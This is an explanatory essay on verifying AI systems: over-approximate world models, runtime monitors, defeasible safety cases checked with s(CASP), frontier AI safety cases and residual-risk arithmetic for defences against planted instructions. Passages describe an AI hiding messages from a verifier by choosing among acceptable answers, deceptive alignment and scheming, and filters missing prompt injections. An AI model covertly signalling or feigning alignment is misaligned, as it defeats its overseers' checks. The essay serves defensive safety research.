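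The reply argues more convincingly that the world model can be inexact as long as it is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows at least everything the real system can do. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if no one can predict the exact temperature.

### A worked over-approximation

Suppose an AI system schedules work in a server room, and the specification is that the temperature must never exceed 50 degrees. The room starts at 30 degrees, give or take half a degree. At full load it warms by 0.8 to 1.2 degrees a minute, though the engineers don't know these limits exactly.

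A model that uses the average rise of 1 degree a minute predicts 50 degrees after 20 minutes, so it permits a run of that length. The real temperature could then reach 30.5 + 1.2 × 20 = 54.5 degrees, so the guarantee is false even though the average is a good estimate.

An over-approximation instead allows any rise from 0 to 1.5 degrees a minute. If Tₙ is the temperature after n minutes, then

29.5 ≤ Tₙ ≤ 30.5 + 1.5n

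The upper limit reaches 50 at n = 13, so the verifier approves runs of up to 13 minutes. This is overcautious, since a run of 16 minutes would really end at 49.7 degrees at most. But every approved run is safe, because of a simple argument about sets of possible behaviours:

Real ⊆ Model and Model ⊆ Safe, therefore Real ⊆ Safe

The verifier proves that everything the model allows is safe. Somebody has to establish separately that the model includes everything the real room can do, because no calculation inside the model can show this. For example, the model may not include a fan failure after which the room warms by 2.5 degrees a minute and a 13-minute run ends above 60 degrees.

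The engineers could look for evidence in past measurements. If they record 3,000 minutes at full load and never see a rise above 1.5 degrees, they can be 95 percent confident that such a rise happens in fewer than about one minute in a thousand, provided the minutes are independent and future ones resemble them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for turning this into a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

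(1 − ε)ⁿ

This requires the chance of an error at each step to be at most ε, whatever happened in earlier steps. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 98.7 percent for one 13-minute run, but only 27 percent for a hundred runs in a row. The true figure may be much higher, since not every departure from the model overheats the room. Still, fifty hours of clean measurements support a far weaker guarantee than "proved" suggests. They provide even less assurance against an attacker, who can choose when the fan fails.

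Physical limits provide stronger evidence. Suppose a circuit breaker limits the power to the room, and an engineer calculates that the machines could warm it by at most 2.5 degrees a minute even with no cooling. A model with that limit permits runs of 7 minutes, since 30.5 + 2.5 × 7 = 48. The model remains correct if every fan fails, but not if the room catches fire or somebody bypasses the breaker.

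The same approach gives useless results for systems whose behaviour nobody can bound so tightly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by allowing each person a range of possible behaviour. If the model allows someone who reads the assistant's message to do anything at all, it includes what that person will actually do, but it also includes them doing harm after any message, so the verifier would have to reject everything the assistant writes. With a narrower model, the verifier could accept some messages, but someone would have to justify excluding the other reactions. The reply accepts much of this. It does not present the approach as promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids.

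The reply's biological example shows how an over-approximation can cover less than it seems to. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, the reply proposes checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. As is usual with cautious checks, this one would also reject some acceptable cases, including useful gene therapies. But it covers only infection, and a DNA sequence might be harmful in other ways that would have to be checked separately before anyone could call it safe.

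### Monitors and backup systems

Engineers can't be sure that the room will stay within the model, so they can also measure it while the system runs. A runtime monitor checks whether the model allows what is happening and, if not, hands control to a simpler backup. Both the 2024 paper and the reply rely on this kind of monitoring. The paper adds that switching off a system, such as the controller of a moving car, may itself be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the system to a safe state.

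In the server room, the model could go back to a limit of 1.5 degrees a minute, with a monitor that cuts the load if the room warms faster. Suppose the monitor takes three minutes to detect the fault and cut the load. In the worst case, the fault begins three minutes before the end of a run, and the room warms by 7.5 degrees in that time. A run of n minutes is safe if 30.5 + 1.5(n − 3) + 7.5 ≤ 50, which permits 11 minutes, compared with 7 without the monitor. If the monitor takes only one minute, a run can last 12 minutes.

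These calculations still use the figure of 2.5 degrees a minute. A monitor can detect that the model is wrong, but whether the backup acts in time depends on another assumption about the world, which is how fast things can go wrong afterwards. Here the circuit breaker limits that speed. The table-tennis robot that the reply cites has no such limit. Its designers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs, which worked well enough to beat most people. Nobody has certified how large the error can be, though this matters little in table tennis because the worst likely outcome is a lost point.

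A backup cannot undo some harms, such as the assistant mailing a secret to an outsider. The message has to be checked before it is sent, so the check is a filter and has the same weaknesses as any other filter. One design in the reply requires the verifier to approve only actions after which the backup can still restore safety. Under this rule, the assistant could save a draft in a folder where the operator can delete it, but could not send a message.

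A monitor also detects only the departures it measures. In Anthropic's tests, the decisive assumption was easy to observe. Anthropic later searched the transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses, and a program that watched for the same signs during the tests might have stopped the tests in time. Deciding what to measure is much harder for an assumption such as "the user will not misinterpret this advice".

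The AI system may itself be the attacker. It could hide a message in its choice among several answers that all pass verification. If k answers are acceptable, the choice can carry up to log₂ k bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand answers. The reply suggests having the verifier also prove that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or withhold it. That would work for some mathematical problems, but most useful tasks have many good answers. For these, it suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

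### Where the research stands in 2026

AI has taken over much of the work of writing proofs for software and mathematics, as Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped in 2024. Besides the compression library, it has produced a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Checking such proofs has also become less dependent on any one program. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written checkers in different programming languages, so running a second checker may reveal an error in the first.

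AI systems also write formal models of existing software. *Specula* (2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 concurrent and distributed systems. A program found 200 of them by searching AI-written models for sequences of events that break a rule. The researchers had reported 89 of the bugs, and developers had confirmed 68. Finding bugs requires a less accurate model than proving a guarantee does. If an error in the model produces a false bug, developers can check it against the real code and dismiss it. But if a model used to prove a guarantee leaves out something the real system can do, developers may get no warning of the omission.

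Progress has therefore been fastest on the verifier. Specifications for ordinary software have also become easier to write, but the world model remains the weak point for a general-purpose assistant that deals with people. For now, an operator would do better to ask for narrow guarantees that depend little on the world model. If the assistant can pay invoices only through a small program that caps payments at 1,000 euros a day, engineers can prove that the limit holds without predicting what the assistant will try or what anyone will write to it. They still have to make sure that the assistant has no other way to pay.

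## Machine-checked safety arguments and their exceptions

Suppose engineers have proved that the assistant's payment program never pays out more than 1,000 euros a day. To rely on this limit, the operator also needs to know that the assistant has no other way to pay, and the evidence for that will probably come from tests and from a review of the assistant's permissions. A safety case brings such material together in one argument that the system is safe enough to use. (Engineers speak of an assurance case when the argument may also be about security or other properties.)

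Safety cases rarely rely on deduction alone. If an engineer reviews an assistant's permissions and finds no other way for it to pay, it is reasonable to conclude that there is none. But the conclusion would lose its support if the engineer had reviewed last year's version of the assistant. A claim like this, which undermines a step of an argument if it is true, is called a defeater.

### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

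An inference is defeasible if its premises normally justify its conclusion but new information can remove that justification. Rushby (2013) gives the standard example in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*. We conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird and birds can fly, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

Deductive inference never works this way. If the axioms Γ entail α, then they still entail α after any further axiom β joins them:

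if Γ ⊨ α, then Γ ∪ {β} ⊨ α

Probabilistic inference responds to new information by changing a probability. A reviewer might be 95 percent sure that the assistant has no other way to pay, and only 60 percent sure after learning that the permissions review is a year old. With a defeasible argument, which assigns no probability, the reviewer either keeps the conclusion or withdraws it, and can name the reason for withdrawing it.

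*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater, which for the payment limit could be:

- **Rebutting**, a reason to think the claim is false: a bank statement shows that the assistant paid out 3,000 euros in one day.
- **Undermining**, a reason to distrust the evidence: the engineer reviewed the permissions before the browser received a login for the company's bank.
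- **Undercutting**, a reason why the conclusion may be false even if the premises are true: the operator runs two copies of the payment program, and each has its own limit.

### A small safety case as a program

The operator could write the payment argument as an answer set program:

```
withinLimit ← capEnforced, onlyRoute, not defeated(combination)
capEnforced ← proofChecked, not defeated(proof)
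onlyRoute   ← permissionsReviewed, not defeated(review)
defeated(S) ← doubt(D, S), not refuted(D)

proofChecked
permissionsReviewed
```

Under the top rule, the assistant stays within its limit if the payment program enforces the cap, that program is the only route for payments, and nothing defeats the step that combines these two claims. The next two rules derive the claims from the evidence. Under the fourth, a doubt D defeats step S unless somebody has refuted D. As before, "not" is negation as failure, so "not X" succeeds when the logic program cannot prove X.

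The records contain both pieces of evidence and no doubts. The program therefore derives capEnforced and onlyRoute, and from them the top claim, withinLimit.

Now a tester notices that the browser is logged in to the company's bank, and adds one fact:

```
doubt(bankLogin, review)
```

Nobody has refuted this doubt, so the program derives defeated(review). It can then no longer derive onlyRoute or the top claim, which depends on it. It can still derive the claim that the payment program enforces the cap, so the engineers know they don't have to redo the proof. If the bank confirms that the login can only view balances, the tester can record refuted(bankLogin), and the program derives the top claim again.

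While the doubt stands, the program does not conclude that the assistant breaks its limit. It has only stopped concluding that the assistant keeps to it. To conclude that the limit is broken, the program needs the other kind of negation in this type of language, classical negation, which the author writes with a minus sign:

```
-withinLimit ← paidInOneDay(A), A > 1000
```

This rule requires a positive record of an excessive payment. Suppose the operator records a payment of 3,000 euros and nobody has recorded any doubts. The program then derives both withinLimit and -withinLimit, which cannot both be true, so the program has no answer set. The operator learns that something in the argument is wrong, but not which step is faulty.

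### How s(CASP) analyses a full safety case

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, used this approach on a safety case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone. Their reasoner, s(CASP), starts from a question and works backwards through the rules and facts that bear on it. Its explanations therefore leave out the rest of the safety case, which makes them easier to read. The analysis has four stages:

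1. The authors of the safety case break each statement into an object, a property and an environment. "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment" becomes the software, fitness for purpose and the intended environment. A language model can suggest this breakdown, though Murugesan and colleagues describe that feature as limited.
2. A plugin translates the safety case into a program. Evidence becomes facts, claims become predicates and arguments become rules. Defeaters become integrity constraints, which are conditions that no answer set may violate.
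3. Experts add rules that describe what a good safety case of this kind must contain.
4. s(CASP) tries to prove the top claim. If it succeeds, it prints the justification. If it fails, the user asks it to prove the negation of the claim, and the justification for that lists the unresolved defeaters.

The two kinds of negation do different jobs here. Negation as failure lets s(CASP) explain why a claim has no proof, while classical negation lets the experts impose specific restrictions. Murugesan and colleagues describe six checks, some of which concern "theories", their name for reusable pieces of argument:

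| Check | Fault that it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The top claim has no proof, or a defeater is unresolved | Nobody has answered a reviewer's doubt |
| Correct use of theories | The author applied a theory to the wrong kind of object, or left out something it requires | A theory about software testing is missing its test results |
| Consistency | Two claims conflict | Software has "no vulnerabilities" but also "residual security risks" |
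| Adequacy | A claim lacks support that an expert rule requires | Nothing shows that the drone's software is innocuous |
| Completeness | One object lacks a property that all objects of its type need | The security assessment is not marked as finished |
| Compatibility of theories | Two theories conflict | Two theories assume different levels of an aviation software standard |

Most of these checks depend on what the experts thought to write. The program cannot detect a conflict between "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" until a rule makes them incompatible. Murugesan and colleagues give the motivating example of a father deciding whether Tim, a college student, is a safe driver for his son. The argument for Tim cites testimonials but includes no evidence about the condition of his car. s(CASP) would report the gap only if somebody had written a rule requiring such evidence.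 If one testimonial mentioned a minor accident, somebody would have to read it and record the accident, because the program receives the testimonial as a fact with a link to a document.

The evaluation by Murugesan and colleagues is limited. They report positive feedback from people who write and assess safety cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but give no figures for faults found or time saved.

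### Why formalise the argument at all?

Rushby's main reason is that people review safety cases unreliably. A real safety case typically runs to thousands of pages. When William Greenwell and colleagues examined three industrial safety cases, they found fallacies in all of them, and the two reviewers of each case found considerably different flaws. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds that review is still usually manual, and that reviewers can end up concentrating on presentation because the argument is hard to extract.

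Rushby separates two sources of doubt. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and a proof tool can largely remove it. Epistemic doubt is about whether the premises are accurate and complete, and people have to address it. If a machine checks the logic, reviewers can focus on the premises.

His worked example is a control system with three hazards. As soon as he started to formalise the written argument, he found that a paragraph about software development standards did not connect to the rest. He also gave each premise p a switch d, so that the premise becomes

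¬d → p

With d false, the proof can use p. A reviewer who doubts p sets d to true and sees whether the proof still works.

In the example, reviewers worry that two of the hazards might occur together. The developers add a premise that a system which handles each hazard separately also handles both at once. The reviewers doubt this and turn on its switch, and the proof of safety fails. The developers then cite a similar system that coped with the combined hazard, but the reviewers doubt that it was similar enough, so the proof fails again. Finally the developers argue that two independent lines of argument are sufficient together, even if each has flaws. The reviewers accept this as a new premise,

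¬( d₁ ∧ d₂ )

which means that at most one of their two doubts is justified, and the proof succeeds. That is a large concession. Independence makes it less likely that both doubts are justified, but doesn't rule it out. The tool shows exactly what the reviewers conceded, and they still have to decide whether they should have.

Rushby prefers ordinary logic to a special logic for defeasible reasoning because he thinks a finished safety case should have answered every credible objection, so that its conclusion follows deductively. His method is also more cautious if someone forgets to set the switch d, because the reasoner must then allow for d being true, and any proof that needs p fails. The payment program instead treats an unrecorded doubt as absent. Rushby later joined the s(CASP) project, so the two approaches may be compatible.

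*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) turned these ideas into a general method. Every step should be deductive if possible, which usually means adding a "side claim". For example, the step from "every listed hazard is handled" to "the system is safe" needs a side claim that the list is exhaustive. If there is no evidence for the side claim yet, the safety case's writers can insert an unsupported claim that something is missing, which remains visible as a reminder.

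The method also requires evidence that helps distinguish a claim from its opposite. A month without excessive payments is weak evidence for the assistant's limit if no large invoices arrived, because an assistant without a limit would have the same record. To offset the tendency to look only for supporting evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that another team build a "countercase", an argument that the top claim is false.

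A safety case is called indefeasible if its developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Other doubts may remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this standard to the most capable general-purpose models. The top claim has no support until the developers have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. An automated reasoner can easily check whether each recorded doubt has such a decision, but it can't tell whether anybody searched hard for doubts, which the standard also depends on.

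### Graydon's objection

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising safety arguments or similar ones. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. According to Graydon, only Rushby openly treated the benefit as a hypothesis that needed testing.

The objection rests on the distinction between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a flaw in the form of an argument, so it remains visible even if meaningless symbols replace the words. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. Graydon illustrates an informal fallacy with a short program that contains the facts that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river. The derivation is valid, but "bank" means a financial institution in one fact and the edge of a river in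 the other.

Graydon then went back to the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in the three industrial safety cases. In 16, the reasons given were not appropriate to the claim, and another 10 involved ambiguous language. None was strictly formal. This weakens Rushby's use of the same study, because the reviewers had disagreed about errors that a proof checker would not detect either. Graydon notes that nobody knew how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies.

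Formalising a safety argument can also make it harder to understand. Managers, mechanical engineers and operators use a safety case throughout a system's life, and many of them cannot read formal logic. If their misunderstandings cause more safety errors than the checker prevents, formalising the argument will have made the system less safe.

Graydon's objection is convincing against proof checking alone but less so against the expert rules in s(CASP). Five of the 45 fallacies were omissions of key evidence, and an adequacy rule could detect such an omission if an expert had anticipated it. Rushby's disconnected paragraph suggests that formalising an argument can expose gaps before any checker runs, though a careful reader might have noticed that gap too. Still, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) found that most logic-based work concentrates on logical fallacies.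 Language models can search for a wider range of defeaters, but their coverage is limited and people have to judge the results.

Graydon proposed an experiment that could show how much machine-checking the logic of a safety argument helps reviewers. One group would look only for informal fallacies, as if a machine had already checked the logic, and another would look for both formal and informal fallacies. The experimenters would then compare how long the groups take and count the formal fallacies the second group misses.

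*An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* describes a controlled experiment with a method that breaks an argument into parts such as the claim, its grounds and the rule that links them. Participants evaluated and communicated the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words. The method helped with only one article, and participants generally found the structures hard to produce. The experiment involved no machine checking, so its results are more relevant to the effort of structuring an argument than to the value of an automated reasoner.

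In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), 13 engineers at Bosch tried explanations of why a design had failed verification. They were more comfortable with the explanations than with the raw output, but the study had no separate control group. The study of cloud access policies is more encouraging, because a tool made reviewers much more accurate. But a policy has a precise meaning that a program can calculate, unlike most statements in a safety case.

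### Safety cases for frontier AI

British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the practice.

Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI literature treats hazards inconsistently. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and severity is a separate matter. Some influential work on AI safety cases considers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal then becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm. A developer can reasonably write a safety case about catastrophes alone, but its top claim should then be that the system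 will not cause a catastrophe, which is much weaker than a claim that the system is safe.

Feakins and colleagues also object that these safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. They want the argument to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. An AI developer who argues mainly from tests of the finished model has much less evidence left if the tests missed something.

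In Feakins and colleagues' own example, the top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. It requires controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards. They present it as an illustration and acknowledge that there are many other hazards, so a finished version would need the side claim that its list of hazards is exhaustive.

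In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) address the problem that AI can now help produce a coherent safety case that nobody involved really understands, whereas a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system. Pressure to release systems quickly also leaves less time for scrutiny.

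Their remedy is a Personal Understanding Statement from whoever makes the decision, with the top claim that this person understands enough to decide. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why this was the right decision to consider. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers may rely on experts for parts they do not understand, but must justify that trust. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it.

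Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They started from Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 model was not capable of dangerous scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals. They found serious defeaters that they could not resolve for RobotCorp's purposes, so they replaced the decision to deploy the agent with one to invest in more controls and evidence. They also compared their safety case with guidance on human insiders and found that they had overlooked the possibility that the AI might influence employees. An automated reasoner would not have found this gap, because nothing in the safety case mentioned it.

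The trial suggests that the method can improve a decision. But nobody took the team's tests of understanding, so it remains unknown whether people who pass them make better decisions.

A reasoner could help with the record-keeping behind both proposals:

| Concern | What a reasoner could check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent treatment of hazards | Each hazard in the argument has one definition and an entry in the hazard log | Which harms count, and how much risk is tolerable |
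| Too much focus on release | Each hazard has recorded controls for every stage of the system's life | Whether the controls are good enough |
| Simplified models | Each labelled simplification has a justification | Whether it is accurate enough for this decision |
| Reliance on experts | Each case of reliance has a recorded reason | Whether the experts deserve that trust |
| The decision-maker's understanding | There is evidence for each subject and each ability | Whether the evidence shows real understanding |

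Barrett and colleagues also warn of "pathological coherence", in which a safety case is coherent because its authors left out awkward facts. A consistency check can make this problem worse. An author who deletes the record of the 3,000-euro payment removes the contradiction, and the program again derives that the assistant stays within its limit.

Rushby has suggested keeping human judgements visible inside a formal argument by giving each premise a condition that becomes true only when a reviewer accepts the evidence for that premise. The operator could record who accepted the permissions review and when. If somebody later gives the browser a new login, the operator can withdraw that acceptance, and the reasoner will identify every claim that depended on it.

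## Why logical coverage does not measure residual risk

Suppose the operator adds the missing page filter to the assistant and records that it counters t2, and the reviewers accept every premise of the safety case. The reasoner then derives that every catalogued threat is covered, regardless of how well the filter works.

Suppose attackers plant instructions in ten web pages a year, and the attempts are independent. If the filter has a 1 percent chance of failing on each attempt, the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If the filter has a 50 percent chance of failing, that rises to 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9 percent. The knowledge base contains the same fact in both cases, counters(pageFilter, t2), if "counters" means "stops some attacks", but the fact is false in both cases if it means "stops all attacks".

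To work out residual risk from coverage, the operator has to estimate how often attackers try and how often each defence fails. The operator also needs to know whether the defences tend to fail together, how much damage a successful attack does, and how much harm could come from threats missing from the catalogue.

### Adding up the harm

Go back to the assistant without the page filter. Suppose the operator estimates the probability that each threat causes harm within a year, given the defences in place, at 0.01 for t1, 0.05 for t2 and 0.01 for t3. If H₁, H₂ and H₃ stand for harm from each threat, then

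P(H₁ or H₂ or H₃) ≤ 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.07

The limit holds however the threats are related. Adding the probabilities counts a year with two kinds of harm twice, so the total can be too high but never too low. The true figure is 0.07 if no two kinds of harm ever occur in the same year, about 0.069 if they are independent, and 0.05 if t1 and t3 cause harm only in years when t2 does. If the three estimates are right, the operator can therefore put the figure between 0.05 and 0.07 without knowing how the threats are related.

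Unlisted threats, such as the attack through a data file, add an unknown term u:

P(any harm) ≤ 0.07 + u

The catalogue does not limit u. If u is 0.001, the operator can ignore it, but if u is 0.3, the figure of 0.07 is almost irrelevant. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat totals from partial sets of scenarios as lower bounds.

Coverage can rise a lot while the risk barely changes. A page filter that prevents half of the harm from t2 lowers the total risk from the listed threats from 0.07 to 0.045 and raises coverage from 67 to 100 percent. A filter that prevents a tenth of that harm raises coverage just as much but lowers the total only to 0.065.

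The probabilities do not account for severity. Suppose harm from t1 costs the company 1,000 euros, harm from t2 costs 2,000 and harm from t3 costs a million. Multiplying each cost by its probability gives expected losses of 10, 100 and 10,000 euros a year. About 99 percent of the expected loss comes from t3, which the sandbox covers, but an operator who looked only at the coverage results would work on t2. Expected loss is also an incomplete measure of risk, because a company that could easily pay 10,000 euros every year might not survive losing a million at once.

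A risk estimate has to pair each failure's probability with that failure's severity. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, illustrate this with two invented systems that have the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. In one system the worst failure is among the rarest, and in the other it is the most common. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives a risk of about 1 for the first system and about a million for the second. A published method that recorded frequencies and severities separately rated the two systems as equally safe.

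### Defences that fail together

Suppose the operator installs a second mail filter behind the first, and each misses one planted instruction in a hundred. If the filters fail independently, both miss the same instruction only once in 10,000 attempts:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose both filters use the same software library to read attachments, and the library cannot open a certain file format that attackers use in one attempt out of 200. Both filters then miss every such attempt. To keep each filter's overall failure rate at 0.01, each must also miss about 0.5 percent of the other attempts. If those remaining failures are independent, the chance that both filters miss an instruction is

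0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025² ≈ 0.005

Both filters therefore miss the same instruction about once in 200 attempts, which is 50 times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. The second filter only halves the failure rate. Testing each filter by itself would not reveal the problem, because each still misses one instruction in a hundred. An attacker who learns about the file format can use it every time, and then both filters always fail.

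If the operator has no evidence about how the filters' failures are related, they can safely conclude only that the two filters together miss at most one instruction in a hundred, which is the same limit that one filter alone would give.

Defences can fail together even if they share no parts. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some inputs are simply harder than others, so a failure of one system is a sign that the other is likely to fail too. If pA and pB are the failure rates of the two systems, the chance that both fail is

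pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the probabilities that systems A and B fail on a given input, and the covariance, Cov, measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both. Suppose a tenth of the attacks on the assistant are hard, and each filter misses a tenth of those and none of the others. Each filter's overall failure rate is again 0.01. The fraction of attacks that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the product of their overall failure rates.

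Experiments with independently written programs have confirmed that engineers cannot assume the programs will fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby note that the same line of experiments also found considerable benefits from a second system on average, and that Airbus has used diverse software in its flight controls for many years with apparently no critical failure. But it is difficult to calculate how much a second system helps in a particular case.

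A reasoner can help to find shared causes if somebody has recorded what each defence depends on:

```
sharedCause(D, E, L) ← installed(D), installed(E), D ≠ E,
                       uses(D, L), uses(E, L)
```

For the two mail filters, this query would return the library. It would not find a mistaken idea that the designers of both defences shared. Littlewood and Rushby describe such a case on an Airbus A340 in 2005, when two engines ran out of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier sent the commands. On this flight, a fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The engineers had used the same faulty idea of a "healthy" computer in both the controls and the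 warning system.

### Estimating threats that nobody has seen

A record of past incidents can give the operator some idea of how much the catalogue leaves out. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

N₁ / n

where n is the number of incidents so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If 14 of 200 incidents are of a kind seen only once, the estimate is 14/200, or 7 percent.

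Of the 200 incidents, 14 match none of the others. If we pick one of the 200 at random, the chance that it would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199 is therefore exactly 7 percent. If the next incident comes from the same source as the first 200, the chance that it is new should also be about 7 percent.

This estimate is a share of incidents, not a probability of harm. At ten incidents a year, the operator should expect about 0.7 incidents of a new kind in the next year. The estimate does not indicate whether there is one unseen kind or a thousand, or how much damage they would do. Like coverage percentages, it also depends on how finely an analyst sorts the incidents. An analyst who puts every incident in its own category gets an estimate of 100 percent, and one who calls them all "planted instructions" gets zero.

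The larger problem is the assumption that future incidents will resemble past ones. That may be reasonable for hardware faults or typing errors, but attackers look for whatever the defences miss. Once the operator has blocked the familiar attacks, a larger share of the successful ones will be new, and a new method can go from unknown to common within days of its publication. Any change to the assistant has a similar effect. If all 200 incidents happened before the assistant could pay invoices, none of them was a payment fraud, and the 7 percent does not reflect the risk from that ability.

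Attackers' tools also change. In the UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated company network, one model never succeeded and its successors always did, so a record of the older model's attempts would have been a poor guide to later attacks. The operator also records only the incidents that somebody notices, so an attack that leaves no trace adds nothing to n or N₁, however often it happens. For the assistant, the Good-Turing figure is therefore most useful as a warning, because a high value is good evidence that the catalogue is incomplete, while a low value is only weak evidence that it is nearly complete.

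### Giving a proof a probability

The proof that the assistant's payment program keeps to its daily limit is hard to combine with failure rates, because the program either can exceed the limit or cannot, no matter how often it is used. Littlewood and Rushby solve this by estimating the probability that such a component is perfect, meaning that it will never fail critically however long it runs.

The idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

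Let pA be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly selected demand, and pB the probability that the backup is imperfect. If both numbers are known, then

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

Multiplying is valid here, although it was not for the two mail filters, which may both fail because a particular attack is hard. The backup is either perfect or imperfect, and this does not change from one demand to the next, so once pB is known, a failure of the main system gives no further information about which it is. The formula also cautiously assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does.

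In practice, people have to estimate both numbers, and they may be wrong about both for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reserve a probability C for faults common to both systems, and assume that the whole system fails if there is such a fault. If PA and PB are the estimates for the two systems, the limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

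With C = 0.00001, PA = 0.001 and PB = 0.01, the result is about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Better evidence about the two systems soon stops lowering the result. If PA and PB both fall to 0.0001, their product is one in 100 million, but C keeps the total at about one in 100,000.

Several conditions have to hold:

- Perfection means freedom from critical failures, which is more than having a valid proof. The proof may use the wrong specification.
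- The two systems must share as little as possible, including any mechanism that coordinates them.
- C must be large enough to include every reason for doubting both systems at once.
- If a final test reveals even one failure of the supposedly perfect system, the claim of perfection is lost and engineers have to replace the system.

Littlewood and Rushby considered values of PB between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but acknowledged that nobody had experience in estimating it. Even 0.01 could be optimistic for some verified software. All three verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had bugs, though not all would count as critical failures.

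Suppose the assistant's own judgement lets through one fraudulent payment request in a thousand, and the payment program has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. The same calculation applies if C is small, but the assistant may have another way to pay, such as a browser logged in to the bank. If the operator puts the chance of that at 1 percent, C is 0.01 and the total is also about 0.01. The proof then hardly changes the total, because almost all the risk comes from payments that bypass the program.

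Attackers also break the assumption that demands are selected at random. Someone who finds a request that always fools the assistant raises PA to 1. With the original value of C, the limit becomes about 0.01, the chance that the payment program is imperfect. The proof is still useful because a perfect program withstands every request, but the operator can no longer multiply that 0.01 by one in a thousand.

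The simple product does not account for the possibility that an assessor's beliefs about pA and pB depend on each other, a problem that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby describe one response, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that pA is below 0.0001, and 90 percent confident that pB is, can be 85 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The combined doubt is at most 15 percent, the sum of 5 and 10, whether or not the beliefs are related.

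### Computing confidence in a safety argument

That 85 percent measures confidence in a claim about risk, not the risk itself. Someone can be very sure that a system is dangerous, or unsure about a system that is in fact safe. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence for a whole safety case, usually by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers step by step up to the top claim.

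Graydon and Holloway tested twelve of these methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, which keep disbelief separate from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed it slightly and looked for a result that no sensible reviewer would accept.

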